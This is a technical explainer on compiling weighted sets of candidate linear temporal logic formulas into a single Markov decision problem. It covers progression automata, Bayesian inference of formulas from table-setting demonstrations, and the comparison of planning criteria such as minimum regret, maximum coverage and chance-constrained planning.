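# Compiling a weighted set of candidate LTL formulas into one planning problem

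## Temporal formulas, automata and where the candidates come from

Planning with uncertain specifications is the problem of choosing actions for a task when the planner has several possible definitions of the task, each with a probability. The problem comes up when a robot learns by watching people. Suppose that several people show a robot how to set a dinner table, and that in every demonstration the plates go down before the cutlery. This order could be a social convention that the robot ought to follow, or it could be a coincidence, in which case following it would restrict the robot unnecessarily. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) introduces the problem with this example and argues that an ideal learner would consider both hypotheses while it performs the task.

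The learner needs a language for stating each hypothesis precisely enough to check. Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Each hypothesis is one LTL formula, called a *candidate*. The candidates and their probabilities, which sum to one, make up a *weighted set*, also known as a *belief*.

### Traces and formulas

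The smallest part of an LTL formula is a proposition, a statement that is either true or false at any moment. For the dinner table, the proposition "fork" is true when the fork is in its correct place. A labeling function maps the physical state of the world to truth values for all the propositions. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) built one for a real table. A motion-capture system tracked eight dining pieces, and a proposition became true once its piece was within a set tolerance of its target position.

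A *trace* is the resulting sequence of truth values, with one entry per time step. Someone who places the plate and then the bowl on an empty table produces the trace { }, {plate}, {plate, bowl}, where each pair of braces holds the propositions that are true at that step. Standard LTL applies to infinite traces. The trace of a finished table can be extended to an infinite one by repeating its last entry, since nothing changes while nobody touches the table.

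Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next") is true at a step if φ is true at the following step. X fork means that the fork will be in place one step from now.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step. F bowl means that the bowl gets to its place sooner or later.
- G φ ("globally") is true if φ is true now and at every later step. If "contact" stands for a wrist coming too close to the centerpiece, G ¬contact means that this never happens.
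- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that one. ¬bowl U plate means that the bowl stays off the table until the plate is on it. It also means that the plate does arrive at some point.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. Shorter formulas can be joined to express longer requirements. For example, the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl form a stack, so they must be placed in that order. The formula for this order is (¬bowl U small plate) ∧ (¬small plate U dinner plate). *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives this as a general pattern for sequencing events.

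The definition of "until" above is the standard one. Shah, Li and Shah print a different version, in which ψ must become true strictly later than now and φ must still be true at that moment. Read literally, their version would reject a trace in which the plate is in place at the first step and the bowl is added at the second. Their computations use rewriting rules that follow the standard definition, so the printed version is probably a mistake that doesn't affect their results.

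### Safe, co-safe and obligation formulas

A formula is *co-safe* if every trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees the formula is true, however the trace continues. F bowl is co-safe because once the bowl is in place, nothing that happens later can make the formula false. A formula is *safe* if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that guarantees the formula is false. G ¬contact is safe because a single contact is enough to violate it. The class can often be recognized from the formula's syntax. Formulas built from propositions and their negations using ∧, ∨, X, F and U are always co-safe. Those built with G instead of F, and "release" (the dual of "until") instead of U, are always safe.

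An *obligation* is a Boolean combination of safe and co-safe formulas. Obligations form the second level of Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's hierarchy of temporal properties. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) shows that obligations keep most of the simplicity of logic on finite traces even though they describe infinite ones. Shah, Li and Shah need only the simplest case, one safe formula and one co-safe formula joined by "and". This covers tasks in which some things must never happen and others must get done, possibly in a certain order.

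The class leaves out requirements such as G F kitchen, which makes a patrolling robot keep returning to the kitchen forever. How much this matters depends on the application. Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* that obligations make up 40 of the 55 patterns in a widely used catalogue by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues, but only a little over 27% of the 959 specifications from a competition for tools that generate controllers automatically. The restriction matters little for a task with a natural end, such as setting a table.

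### Progression

*Progression* is a method for checking a formula against a trace one step at a time. It takes the current formula and the truth values at the current step, and it returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy from the next step on. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza developed it for planning in the 1990s. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, set out the rules in full. A proposition turns into "true" or "false" according to the current step. For "not", "and" and "or", one progresses the parts and joins the results again. The temporal operators have these rules:

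prog(X φ) = φ

prog(F φ) = prog(φ) ∨ F φ

prog(G φ) = prog(φ) ∧ G φ

prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The rule for F, for example, works because "eventually φ" is true now if φ is true now or if "eventually φ" is true at the next step.

For example, the requirement "not bowl until plate, and eventually bowl" is written (¬bowl U plate) ∧ F bowl. If the table is empty at the first step, "plate" progresses to false and "¬bowl" to true. The first half becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬bowl U plate)), which simplifies to ¬bowl U plate. The second half becomes false ∨ F bowl, which simplifies to F bowl. The formula is unchanged because nothing has happened yet.

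If the plate is placed next, without the bowl, "plate" progresses to true and so does the whole first half, leaving only F bowl. When the bowl follows, F bowl progresses to true and the task is complete. If the bowl is placed first instead, both "plate" and "¬bowl" progress to false. The first half then becomes false, and so does the whole formula, which stays false even if the plate is placed afterwards.

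Working through every case gives the following table.

| Current formula | Neither in place | Plate only | Bowl only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬bowl U plate) ∧ F bowl | no change | F bowl | false | true |
| F bowl | no change | no change | true | true |
| true | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| false | no change | no change | no change | no change |

This table is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Its states are the four formulas in the left-hand column, and it reads the trace one entry at a time. It is deterministic because progression gives exactly one result for each formula and each entry. A candidate that has reached "true" or "false" is *decided*, meaning that no later event can change its truth.

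Some formulas never reach "true". Suppose the requirement also includes G ¬fork, so the fork must stay off the table. Once the plate and the bowl are in place, the remaining formula is G ¬fork. Nothing is left to do, but placing a fork later would still break the rule. Duret-Lutz and colleagues describe how to judge a trace that stays in such a state forever. For an obligation, one only needs to look at the outermost temporal operators of the remaining formula, count G as satisfied and F and U as unsatisfied, and combine the results using the formula's own "and", "or" and "not". A trace therefore satisfies the requirement if it stays at G ¬fork, but not if it stays at F bowl.

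The list of states has to be finite, and progression alone does not ensure this. For example, suppose the formula is F(plate ∧ F bowl), and the plate is on the table while the bowl is missing. The first step gives F bowl ∨ F(plate ∧ F bowl). The second gives F bowl ∨ F bowl ∨ F(plate ∧ F bowl), and each further step adds another copy of F bowl. These results all mean the same thing, but a program that compares them symbol by symbol would treat each as a new state. Duret-Lutz and colleagues use the classical remedy of merging formulas that are equivalent in propositional logic, which guarantees a finite list. Even with merging, repeated progression can make a formula grow exponentially, according to *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026). Earlier work found that simplifying after every step keeps formulas manageable in most practical uses, although some pathological cases remain.

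### From one formula to a decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of acting under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(x′ | x, a) that action a in state x leads to state x′, and a reward for each state. A *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in each state. In the simulated dinner table of Shah, Li and Shah, a state records which of the eight objects are in place, giving 2⁸ = 256 states. Each action tries to place one object and succeeds 80% of the time.

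The transition probabilities and the reward both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. This Markov property makes MDPs tractable, but it also makes them a poor fit for temporal formulas. Consider again (¬bowl U plate) ∧ F bowl, and two runs that start from an empty table. In the first, the robot places the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies the formula. In the second, it places the bowl first, which violates the formula. Both runs end in the same environment state, so a reward for that final state cannot distinguish them. Penalizing the state in which only the bowl is in place would work here, because only runs that violate the formula pass through it. But suppose that a robot must stay out of a green room until it has visited a red one, and that the environment state records only its position. The state then does not show whether being in the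 green room is a violation, because that depends on whether the robot has already visited the red room.

The solution is to add the state of the automaton to the state of the environment. Each state of the new MDP is a pair (x, q), where x describes the table and q is the formula that remains. When the robot acts, x changes to x′ with the same probability as before, and q changes to prog(q, f(x′)), where f is the labeling function. The second change involves no chance of its own. In the example, with the plate and the bowl as the only objects, the environment has four states and the automaton has four, which makes 16 pairs. Starting from an empty table and moving one object at a time, the robot can reach only five of them:

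- nothing in place, with the full formula remaining
- plate in place, with F bowl remaining
- bowl in place, with "false"
- both in place, with "true"
- both in place, with "false"

The last two pairs correspond to the two earlier runs, which the new state space distinguishes, so the reward can now depend on the current state alone. Shah, Li and Shah give +1 when the remaining formula is "true" or a purely safe formula such as G ¬fork, −1 when it is "false", and 0 in all other states. Giving +1 for a safe remainder makes sense only if the episode stops there, since otherwise the robot could collect the reward and then break the rule.

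The memory matters for choosing actions as well as for scoring them. Abate and colleagues describe a robot that has to visit a red zone once and, from some point on, stay in a yellow zone forever. From the same spot, it should head for red if it has not been there yet and for yellow if it has. The policy does not need the entire history, which grows with every step. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) proved in *LTL2Action* that the best policy that uses only the environment state and the remaining formula achieves the same expected discounted reward as the best policy that uses the whole history.

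### Inferring candidates from demonstrations

Tumova and colleagues note two main ways to get a formula. A person can supply it, either directly or through a friendlier interface such as structured English, or a program can learn it from examples of good and possibly bad behavior. The weighted sets in this line of work come from Bayesian specification inference, which Shah, Kamath and colleagues describe in detail. It starts from a prior probability for each possible formula, scores each formula by how well it explains the demonstrations, and returns a posterior distribution over the formulas.

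The space of all LTL formulas is far too large to search, so the method considers only formulas that fit a template with three parts, joined by "and":

- Global clauses, of the form G τ, for conditions that must hold throughout. For the dinner table there is one possible clause, that the demonstrator's wrists stay clear of the centerpiece.
- Eventual clauses, of the form π → F ω, where ω means that a certain piece is in place and π means that the meal calls for that piece. A table without soup may not need a bowl.
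- Ordering clauses, of the form π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), meaning that if the meal calls for piece 1, then piece 2 has to wait for it.

Within this template, choosing a formula means choosing which clauses to include. The prior includes each possible global and eventual clause independently with probability 0.8. For the ordering clauses, the researchers tried three priors: a single sequence of all the pieces, several separate chains, and a forest of tree-shaped orders. All three ensure the ordering clauses never contradict one another.

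The likelihood is the less obvious part. Ideally it would be the probability that a person who has a given rule in mind produces a given demonstration, but this depends on the person and the setting, and nobody knows it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues substitute a rule based only on the number of clauses. A formula with N clauses allows 2ᴺ patterns of kept and broken clauses, and only one pattern keeps them all. If every pattern is equally likely in advance, then a demonstration that keeps all of a long list of clauses is less likely to have done so by accident. For a demonstration that satisfies both formula 1 and formula 2, the likelihood ratio is therefore

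P(demonstration | formula 1) / P(demonstration | formula 2) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of clauses. A demonstration that violates a formula gets a small fixed likelihood under it, which the researchers chose so that one violation would cancel the support of four satisfying demonstrations.

This likelihood favors more restrictive formulas. Suppose two candidates are identical except that one adds the clause "plate before fork", and ten demonstrations all happen to follow it. Each demonstration doubles the odds in favor of the stricter candidate, so together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Unless the prior favors the looser candidate by more than that, the stricter one gets the larger weight. This design makes sense because, when the researchers tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses, much of the probability went to simple formulas that every demonstration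 satisfied but that specified little of the task.

But the same design can mistake habits for rules. Six people provided 71 demonstrations of the real table-setting task, in which the only true ordering was dinner plate, small plate, bowl. With the forest prior, the most probable formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon, which happened to be the order in all but four of the demonstrations. Repetition makes this worse, because the method treats every demonstration as independent evidence, even when it is identical to the last. In the simulations in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a learner that received only demonstrations tended to become confident in beliefs that matched the true formula poorly, and the researchers suggest identical demonstrations as one likely cause. A learner that could also perform the task and ask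 whether the result was acceptable did better.

Computing the posterior exactly would require scoring every formula in the template. Even if the ordering part were always one complete sequence of the eight pieces, there would be 2⁹ × 8!, or more than 20 million, combinations. Shah, Kamath and colleagues instead approximated the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of formulas. Each step proposes a new formula and accepts or rejects it based on how its score (prior times likelihood) compares with that of the current one. Over a long run, the walk visits each formula roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. They drew 10,000 samples, with about 100 discarded as a warm-up, and stored the distinct formulas with their estimated probabilities. This list is the weighted set, and its weights have some sampling error.

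Most learners of temporal formulas return a single formula. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) defines the standard problem as finding a smallest formula that fits the examples. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for one minimal formula even when sensor faults may have corrupted the traces. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, keep every consistent formula up to a certain size, as many as 5.1 million, but attach no probabilities and use the set only to decide what to ask a teacher before settling on one formula.

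Shah, Wadhwania and Shah use a weighted set of only two candidates for a table with a fork, a bowl and a plate. The candidate G ¬fork ∧ F bowl has weight 0.7. The other, with weight 0.3, adds the clause ¬bowl U plate. Any run that satisfies the stricter candidate also satisfies the looser one (the paper reverses this by mistake), so a robot that places the plate, then the bowl, and leaves the fork alone satisfies both. Shah, Li and Shah used a larger set, with 25 candidates, for their main experiment. It was the belief that the inference method had produced from 30 of the table-setting demonstrations, and they chose it because it was the most uncertain one available. The true specification was only the fourth most likely candidate.

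## What it means to satisfy a weighted set of formulas

For a single formula, every run of a task either succeeds or fails. A run can satisfy some candidates in a weighted set and violate others, so the planner needs a rule for comparing these mixed outcomes. Shah, Li and Shah propose four rules, which they call criteria. They consider each one a reasonable interpretation and say the choice depends on the application.

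### The four criteria

The candidate formulas are φ₁, …, φₙ, and their weights are w₁, …, wₙ. For a run with trace α, sᵢ(α) is +1 if α satisfies φᵢ and −1 if it does not. Each criterion gives the run a score J(α), and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected score.

- Most likely: J(α) = sₖ(α), where φₖ is the candidate with the largest weight. All other candidates are irrelevant.
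- Maximum coverage: J(α) = s₁(α) + … + sₙ(α). The weights play no role.
- Minimum regret: J(α) = w₁s₁(α) + … + wₙsₙ(α).
- Chance constrained: the same weighted sum, restricted to the likeliest candidates. The planner picks a number δ, goes down the list from the largest weight, and stops as soon as the weights add up to at least 1 − δ.

In the small belief from the previous section, G ¬fork ∧ F bowl has weight 0.7, and a stricter candidate, which also requires the plate to come before the bowl, has weight 0.3. A robot that places only the bowl satisfies the first and violates the second. Its score is 1 under "most likely", 1 − 1 = 0 under maximum coverage, and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 under minimum regret. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained sum contains only the first candidate, so the score is 0.7.

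Shah, Li and Shah recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and minimum regret when a program has inferred them from demonstrations. The other two criteria need less computation because they leave fewer automata to combine. They suit a belief with a few likely candidates and many unlikely ones.

### From scores to probabilities

A score of −1 looks like a punishment for violating a candidate, but it ranks policies exactly as a score of 0 would. Let Pᵢ(π) be the probability that policy π satisfies φᵢ. If a satisfied candidate counts 1 and a violated one counts 0, the expected weighted score is

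V(π) = w₁P₁(π) + … + wₙPₙ(π)

This quantity is the *expected satisfaction* of the policy. If a satisfied candidate scores +1 and a violated one scores −1, candidate i contributes wᵢPᵢ(π) − wᵢ(1 − Pᵢ(π)) = wᵢ(2Pᵢ(π) − 1). Since the weights sum to one, the total is 2V(π) − 1, which increases with V(π), so both scales rank policies in the same order. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah convert a score J on the ±1 scale to (1 + J)/2, which they interpret as the probability that the teacher would accept the run. The robot that places only the bowl scores 0.4, so its run is acceptable with probability 0.7.

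Minimizing regret is therefore equivalent to maximizing expected satisfaction. If the true formula is in the set and the weights are correct, V(π) is the probability that the robot does what the person wanted. The idea predates the name "minimum regret": according to Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in the 1990s how to maximize a positive weighted sum of the probabilities of several temporal properties.

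Maximum coverage is the special case of minimum regret with equal weights. Dividing the maximum-coverage score by n gives the minimum-regret score with every weight set to 1/n, and doesn't change which policy is best. The workshop poster *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019) includes the factor 1/n in its formula for maximum coverage.

The two scales are equivalent except when a run of the compiled problem never finishes. In that problem, unfinished candidates score 0 instead of −1, and Shah, Li and Shah give no reward until every candidate has reached a final state, so a run that stalls forever earns 0. Suppose many candidates conflict and the robot can satisfy at most a group with total weight 0.3. On the ±1 scale, finishing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the policy with the highest reward is to do nothing, even though a run that never places the bowl violates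 F bowl. On the 1/0 scale, finishing earns 0.3 and stalling earns 0. Another option is to keep the ±1 scale, stop each run at a time limit and count unfinished "eventually" clauses as violated.

### Compatible and incompatible goals

Shah, Li and Shah compare the criteria in a small simulated world with a start state and four corners, T0, W0, W1 and W2. The robot can move to any corner from anywhere else. Every candidate forbids T0.

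In one of their cases, the three candidates require the robot to visit W0, W1 and W2 eventually, with weights 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. A single run can satisfy all three. The policy trained for the most likely candidate always visits W0 but may skip the other corners, so it guarantees an expected satisfaction of only 0.4. The policies for maximum coverage and minimum regret visit all three corners, in every possible order, and reach 1. The chance-constrained policy with δ = 0.3 drops the W1 candidate because 0.4 + 0.35 exceeds 0.7. It always visits W0 and W2, which guarantees 0.75.

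Another case has goals that no single run can satisfy together, with weights 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The published formulas contain a misprint, since the first two are identical. The poster has the intended set, with the corners numbered from 1 instead of 0. In the paper's numbering, the candidates are:

- F W1 ∧ G ¬W2, with weight 0.05
- F W0 ∧ G ¬W2, with weight 0.15
- F W2, with weight 0.8

Visiting W0 and W1 while avoiding W2 satisfies two of the three candidates, so maximum coverage selects it, but its expected satisfaction is only 0.2. The minimum-regret policy goes to W2, which satisfies one candidate but has an expected satisfaction of 0.8. If the weights are beliefs about what the person wants, the maximum-coverage policy has an 80% chance of doing the wrong task.

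The two cases also show how expected satisfaction differs from two simpler rules that merge the candidates into one formula. The conjunction joins all the candidates with "and", while the disjunction uses "or". The table gives the behavior each rule requires, apart from avoiding T0.

| Rule | Compatible goals | Incompatible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | visit W0 | visit W2 |
| Maximum coverage | visit all three | visit W0 and W1, avoid W2 |
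| Expected satisfaction | visit all three | visit W2 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | visit W0 and W2 | visit W2 |
| Conjunction | visit all three | impossible |
| Disjunction | visit any one | visit any one |

For any policy, expected satisfaction lies between the probability of satisfying the conjunction and the probability of satisfying the disjunction. A run that satisfies every candidate scores 1 under the conjunction, the disjunction and the weighted sum, and a run that satisfies none scores 0 under all three. A run that satisfies only some scores 0 under the conjunction, 1 under the disjunction and something in between under the weighted sum. The conjunction is a sensible goal when the candidates are compatible and can all be satisfied in the environment. If the candidates conflict, every run scores 0 under the conjunction, so it cannot guide the choice of policy. The disjunction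 is too lenient, because it counts a run as a full success even if the run satisfies only the least likely candidate.

The incompatible goals also show why the name "chance constrained" is misleading. Shah, Li and Shah describe δ as the maximum probability of failure, but δ only determines which candidates stay in the sum. With δ = 0.1, the candidates weighted 0.8 and 0.15 stay. No run can satisfy both, so the best policy goes to W2 and fails with probability 0.2, twice the supposed maximum. Nothing in the criterion detects this. (How much a planner can lose by dropping candidates is the subject of a later section.)

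A real constraint on failure would require V(π) ≥ 1 − δ, and the planner would have to report when no policy meets it. Another possibility is the percentile criterion of Erick Delage and Shie Mannor, which looks for the policy with the highest value that is met or exceeded with a chosen probability under the belief. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) discusses this criterion as an alternative for planning with uncertain rewards.

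### Trading one candidate against another

In the small world above, every action succeeds. When outcomes are uncertain, a policy can also hedge by giving each of two conflicting candidates a moderate chance of being satisfied. Etessami and colleagues use an example with one decision and three actions. Two formulas, φ₁ and φ₂, each require the system to reach a particular end state, and no run can reach both.

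| Action | P(φ₁) | P(φ₂) | P(at least one) | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6p |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8(1 − p) |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last column, p is the weight of φ₁ and 1 − p is the weight of φ₂. The hedging action a₃ has the highest expected satisfaction when p is between 0.375 and 0.833. It beats a₁ when 0.5 > 0.6p, which means p < 0.833, and it beats a₂ when 0.5 > 0.8(1 − p), which means p > 0.375.

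The other rules behave differently. A planner that tries to satisfy only the more likely formula switches from a₂ to a₁ at p = 0.5 and never chooses a₃. At p = 0.6 it picks a₁, with an expected satisfaction of 0.36 instead of 0.5. A planner given the disjunction always chooses a₃, even at p = 0.99, where a₁ would be the better choice. No action can satisfy the conjunction.

In a plot of P(φ₁) against P(φ₂), each action is a point, and a planner that may choose at random can also reach every point on the line segment between two actions. For instance, tossing a fair coin between a₁ and a₃ gives (0.55, 0.25). The *Pareto curve* consists of the achievable points at which neither probability can go up without the other going down. Here it is made up of the line segments from a₁ to a₃ and from a₃ to a₂.

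The weights determine which point on this curve the planner selects. Moving from a₁ to a₃ lowers P(φ₁) by 0.1 and raises P(φ₂) by 0.5, which is an improvement unless φ₁ has more than five times the weight of φ₂ (p > 0.833). As p falls from 1 to 0, the best point jumps from a₁ to a₃ and then to a₂. A point between two actions is never better than both, because all points on a line segment tie at exactly one value of p, and at any other value one of the ends is better.

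Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, turned this connection into an algorithm. It solves a series of weighted-sum problems with different weights and uses the answers to approximate the curve more and more closely. On their benchmarks, it ran up to 150 times faster than earlier methods based on linear programming. Etessami and colleagues proved that even with two formulas, the number of corners on the exact curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, although a close approximation takes only polynomial time.

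### Minimum probabilities and randomization

If φ₁ has weight 0.9, the best action is a₁, with an expected satisfaction of 0.54, compared with 0.5 for a₃. Choosing a₁ over a₃ gains 0.04 but lowers the probability of satisfying φ₂ from 0.5 to zero. If this is unacceptable, the user can set a minimum probability for each formula. Forejt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of query. An achievability query determines whether any policy meets all the minimums, and a numerical query determines how high one probability can go while the others meet theirs.

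If φ₂ must hold with probability at least 0.3, the best single action is a₃, since a₂ never satisfies φ₁. Choosing a₁ 40% of the time and a₃ 60% of the time still satisfies φ₂ with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and it raises the probability of φ₁ from 0.5 to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. This mixture lies on the line segment between a₁ and a₃, so no choice of weights makes it the only optimum.

The difference in this example holds in general. Maximizing expected satisfaction never requires randomization, because some corner of the achievable set is always optimal and a deterministic policy can reach it. Meeting minimum probabilities can require randomization, because the only points that meet them may lie between corners. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) proves that a limited kind of randomization is enough for a wide class of objectives, including all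 probabilities of satisfying formulas. The planner picks one deterministic policy at random before the run starts and follows it throughout. It needs to choose among at most one more policy than there are objectives, so 26 policies are enough for 25 candidates.

Some combinations also require memory. Etessami and colleagues give an example with two goals of the form "return here forever", each of which must succeed with positive probability. The controller has to choose at random on its first visit to a certain state and deterministically on later visits, so it must remember whether it has visited before. The obligations in this report are easier because the compiled state already records the relevant history and each run ends in a state where every candidate has its final value. Etessami and colleagues proved that a randomized policy based only on the current state is enough for goals of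 that type.

A minimum probability protects a candidate across many runs, or before the random choice is made. Once the choice selects a₁, φ₂ cannot be satisfied in that run. This may be a fair compromise for a robot that sets a table every evening, but the protection is weaker for a task that happens only once, because there is no later run in which φ₂ could be satisfied.

### Regret in the usual sense

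In decision theory, the *regret* of a policy is how much worse it does than the best policy for the true situation. For candidate i, this is Pᵢ* − Pᵢ(π), where Pᵢ* is the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy φᵢ. Regan and Boutilier study planners that know only a set of possible reward functions, and they look for the policy whose largest regret over this set is smallest. This criterion, *minimax regret*, uses no weights. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to a finite set of possible MDPs.

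In the three-action example, the highest possible probability of satisfaction is 0.6 for φ₁ and 0.8 for φ₂. The maximum regret is 0.8 for a₁, 0.6 for a₂ and 0.3 for a₃. Minimax regret therefore selects a₃ from the three actions, whatever the weights. At p = 0.9, the "minimum regret" criterion of Shah, Li and Shah selects a₁, which has the highest maximum regret.

Their name is partly justified, because the criterion minimizes the weighted average of the regrets, w₁P₁* + … + wₙPₙ* − V(π), in which only the last term depends on the policy. But a low average doesn't limit the loss under any particular candidate, whereas minimax regret does. If the minimax policy has a maximum regret of 0.3, no other policy can beat it by more than 0.3, whichever candidate is true. Randomization can tighten this bound too, since choosing a₂ a quarter of the time and a₃ otherwise lowers the maximum regret to 0.225.

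Minimax regret can also be harder to compute than a weighted average of rewards, which is itself a reward and so leaves a single MDP to solve. Lutz and colleagues proved that minimax regret is NP-hard even when the planner wants only one policy, if that policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. Their result is less of an obstacle here because their MDPs can differ in how actions work as well as in their rewards, while the candidates in a weighted set all share one environment. If the policy may also be randomized, minimax regret over a finite list of candidates can be written as a linear program with one regret constraint per candidate, as in Regan and Boutilier. The stronger reason for averaging is that the weights contain information from the demonstrations, which minimax regret would ignore.

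### Objections to averaging

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah point out that under their group's earlier method, a policy that tries to satisfy many candidates at once may be more constrained than the task requires. The effect is most extreme when the candidates are nested, so that satisfying the strictest one satisfies all the others. The poster *Planning with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019) gives an example with three corners. One candidate, with weight 0.8, only requires a visit to the third corner. The next, with weight 0.15, requires visits to all three, and the last, with weight 0.05, requires them in a fixed order. Visiting the corners in that order satisfies all three candidates and scores 1, so a candidate that is probably wrong determines the whole route. The inference method from the previous section adds to the problem, since its likelihood already favors strict formulas.

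One reply is that the robot loses nothing that the objective measures. If the order turns out to be unnecessary, the run is still acceptable. The extra visits may waste time or effort, but the remedy is to penalize them in the reward. The weights start to matter when following the stricter candidate could make the run fail. In the example with the bowl and the plate, suppose that placing the bowl alone always works, while placing the plate first works with probability r and otherwise ruins the run. Placing the bowl alone has an expected satisfaction of 0.7 and placing the plate first has r, so the robot follows the stricter candidate only if r is above 0.7.

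In a second, empirical reply, Ankit Shah argues in his thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, that policies planned this way still produce distinct valid executions and make few errors. Shah, Li and Shah tested this on the dinner table, where the eight objects can be placed in 6,720 valid orders. They ran each trained policy 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Candidates used | Different orders | Runs with a violation |
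|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 1,962 | 3 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 4,253 | 5 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 4,882 | 13 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,215 | 10,080 |

The minimum-regret policy produced many different orders, but less than a third of the valid ones. Drawing valid orders uniformly at random would have produced about 6,400 different ones in the same number of runs. The policy for the most likely candidate was more varied only because that candidate lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and about half of the policy's runs violated that constraint. The chance-constrained policies look like the best compromise here, with more than twice the variety of minimum regret and only a few more violations.

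These counts depend on how the robot chose its actions as well as on the criterion. The robot used a softmax rule, which gives actions of nearly equal estimated value nearly equal probability. A planner that broke ties in a fixed way could have the same expected satisfaction with far less variety. The experiment therefore shows that averaging allows varied behavior, but the variety comes from how the policy handles ties.

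Averaging can also have the opposite fault and lead the robot to abandon an unlikely candidate completely, as it did with φ₂ at p = 0.9. This is defensible if the candidates are guesses about one person's intention, since any other choice would make the robot less likely to do what the person wants. It is harder to defend if the candidates are the wishes of different people who are all affected by the result, and minimum probabilities or minimax regret would then be fairer. If a person is available, the robot could also ask before acting.

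A more basic objection is that a probability does not measure importance. Suppose two candidates conflict, one about how the table should look, with weight 0.95, and one about keeping a hot dish away from a child, with weight 0.05. Maximizing expected satisfaction favors the first. But if violating the second would be more than 19 times as bad, it makes sense to satisfy the second, because its probability multiplied by its stakes is larger. A planner can account for this by giving each candidate the weight wᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ measures how much is at stake if φᵢ is correct. The automata stay the same. Demonstrations provide evidence about the probabilities but little evidence about the stakes, so a person has to supply the uᵢ. With these weights, the total is no longer a probability of success.

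In some applications, the weights can only mean importance. *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications*, a workshop abstract about the same four criteria, describes a driver who crosses a solid centerline to pass a stopped vehicle. Nobody doubts that the centerline rule exists. The abstract argues that following every rule is sufficient for safety but not always necessary, which leaves open how much each rule should count.

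Maximum coverage, which the posters define as satisfying the largest set of unique formulas, avoids the issue by treating all formulas alike. However, it doesn't give all experts equal influence. If nine experts propose one formula and a tenth proposes another, the two formulas count equally. An expert could also gain influence by splitting one formula into several. Weighting each formula by the share of experts who support it would solve the first problem, and would again give a weighted sum, with vote shares in place of probabilities.

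People who can't supply weights may still be able to rank the formulas. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) introduces a language for ranking formulas on finite traces. An "ordered disjunction" of A and B means A if possible, and otherwise at least B. A "prioritized conjunction" combines two preferences and makes the first more important. If the first preference is A over B and the second is C over D, the outcomes from best to worst are A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D.

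To plan under uncertainty, Li and colleagues have to turn the ranks into numbers. With four acceptable outcomes, the dissatisfaction scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and failure scores 1. The planner minimizes the expected score, so it is indifferent between getting the second-best outcome for certain and tossing a coin between the best and the third-best, since both options have an expected score of 0.4. This indifference comes from the equal spacing of the scores, and the ranking alone doesn't imply it. A person who would refuse the coin toss needs different spacing, and choosing that spacing means choosing weights.

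## Building one decision problem from many automata

Expected satisfaction depends on the whole run, but standard MDP algorithms need a reward that depends only on the current state. Pairing each environment state with a state of the formula's automaton solves this for a single formula. A weighted set of formulas needs the same pairing with several automata at once, plus a rule that turns their final states into one number. Most of this construction existed before anyone applied it to uncertain specifications.

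### Rewards for histories before 2020

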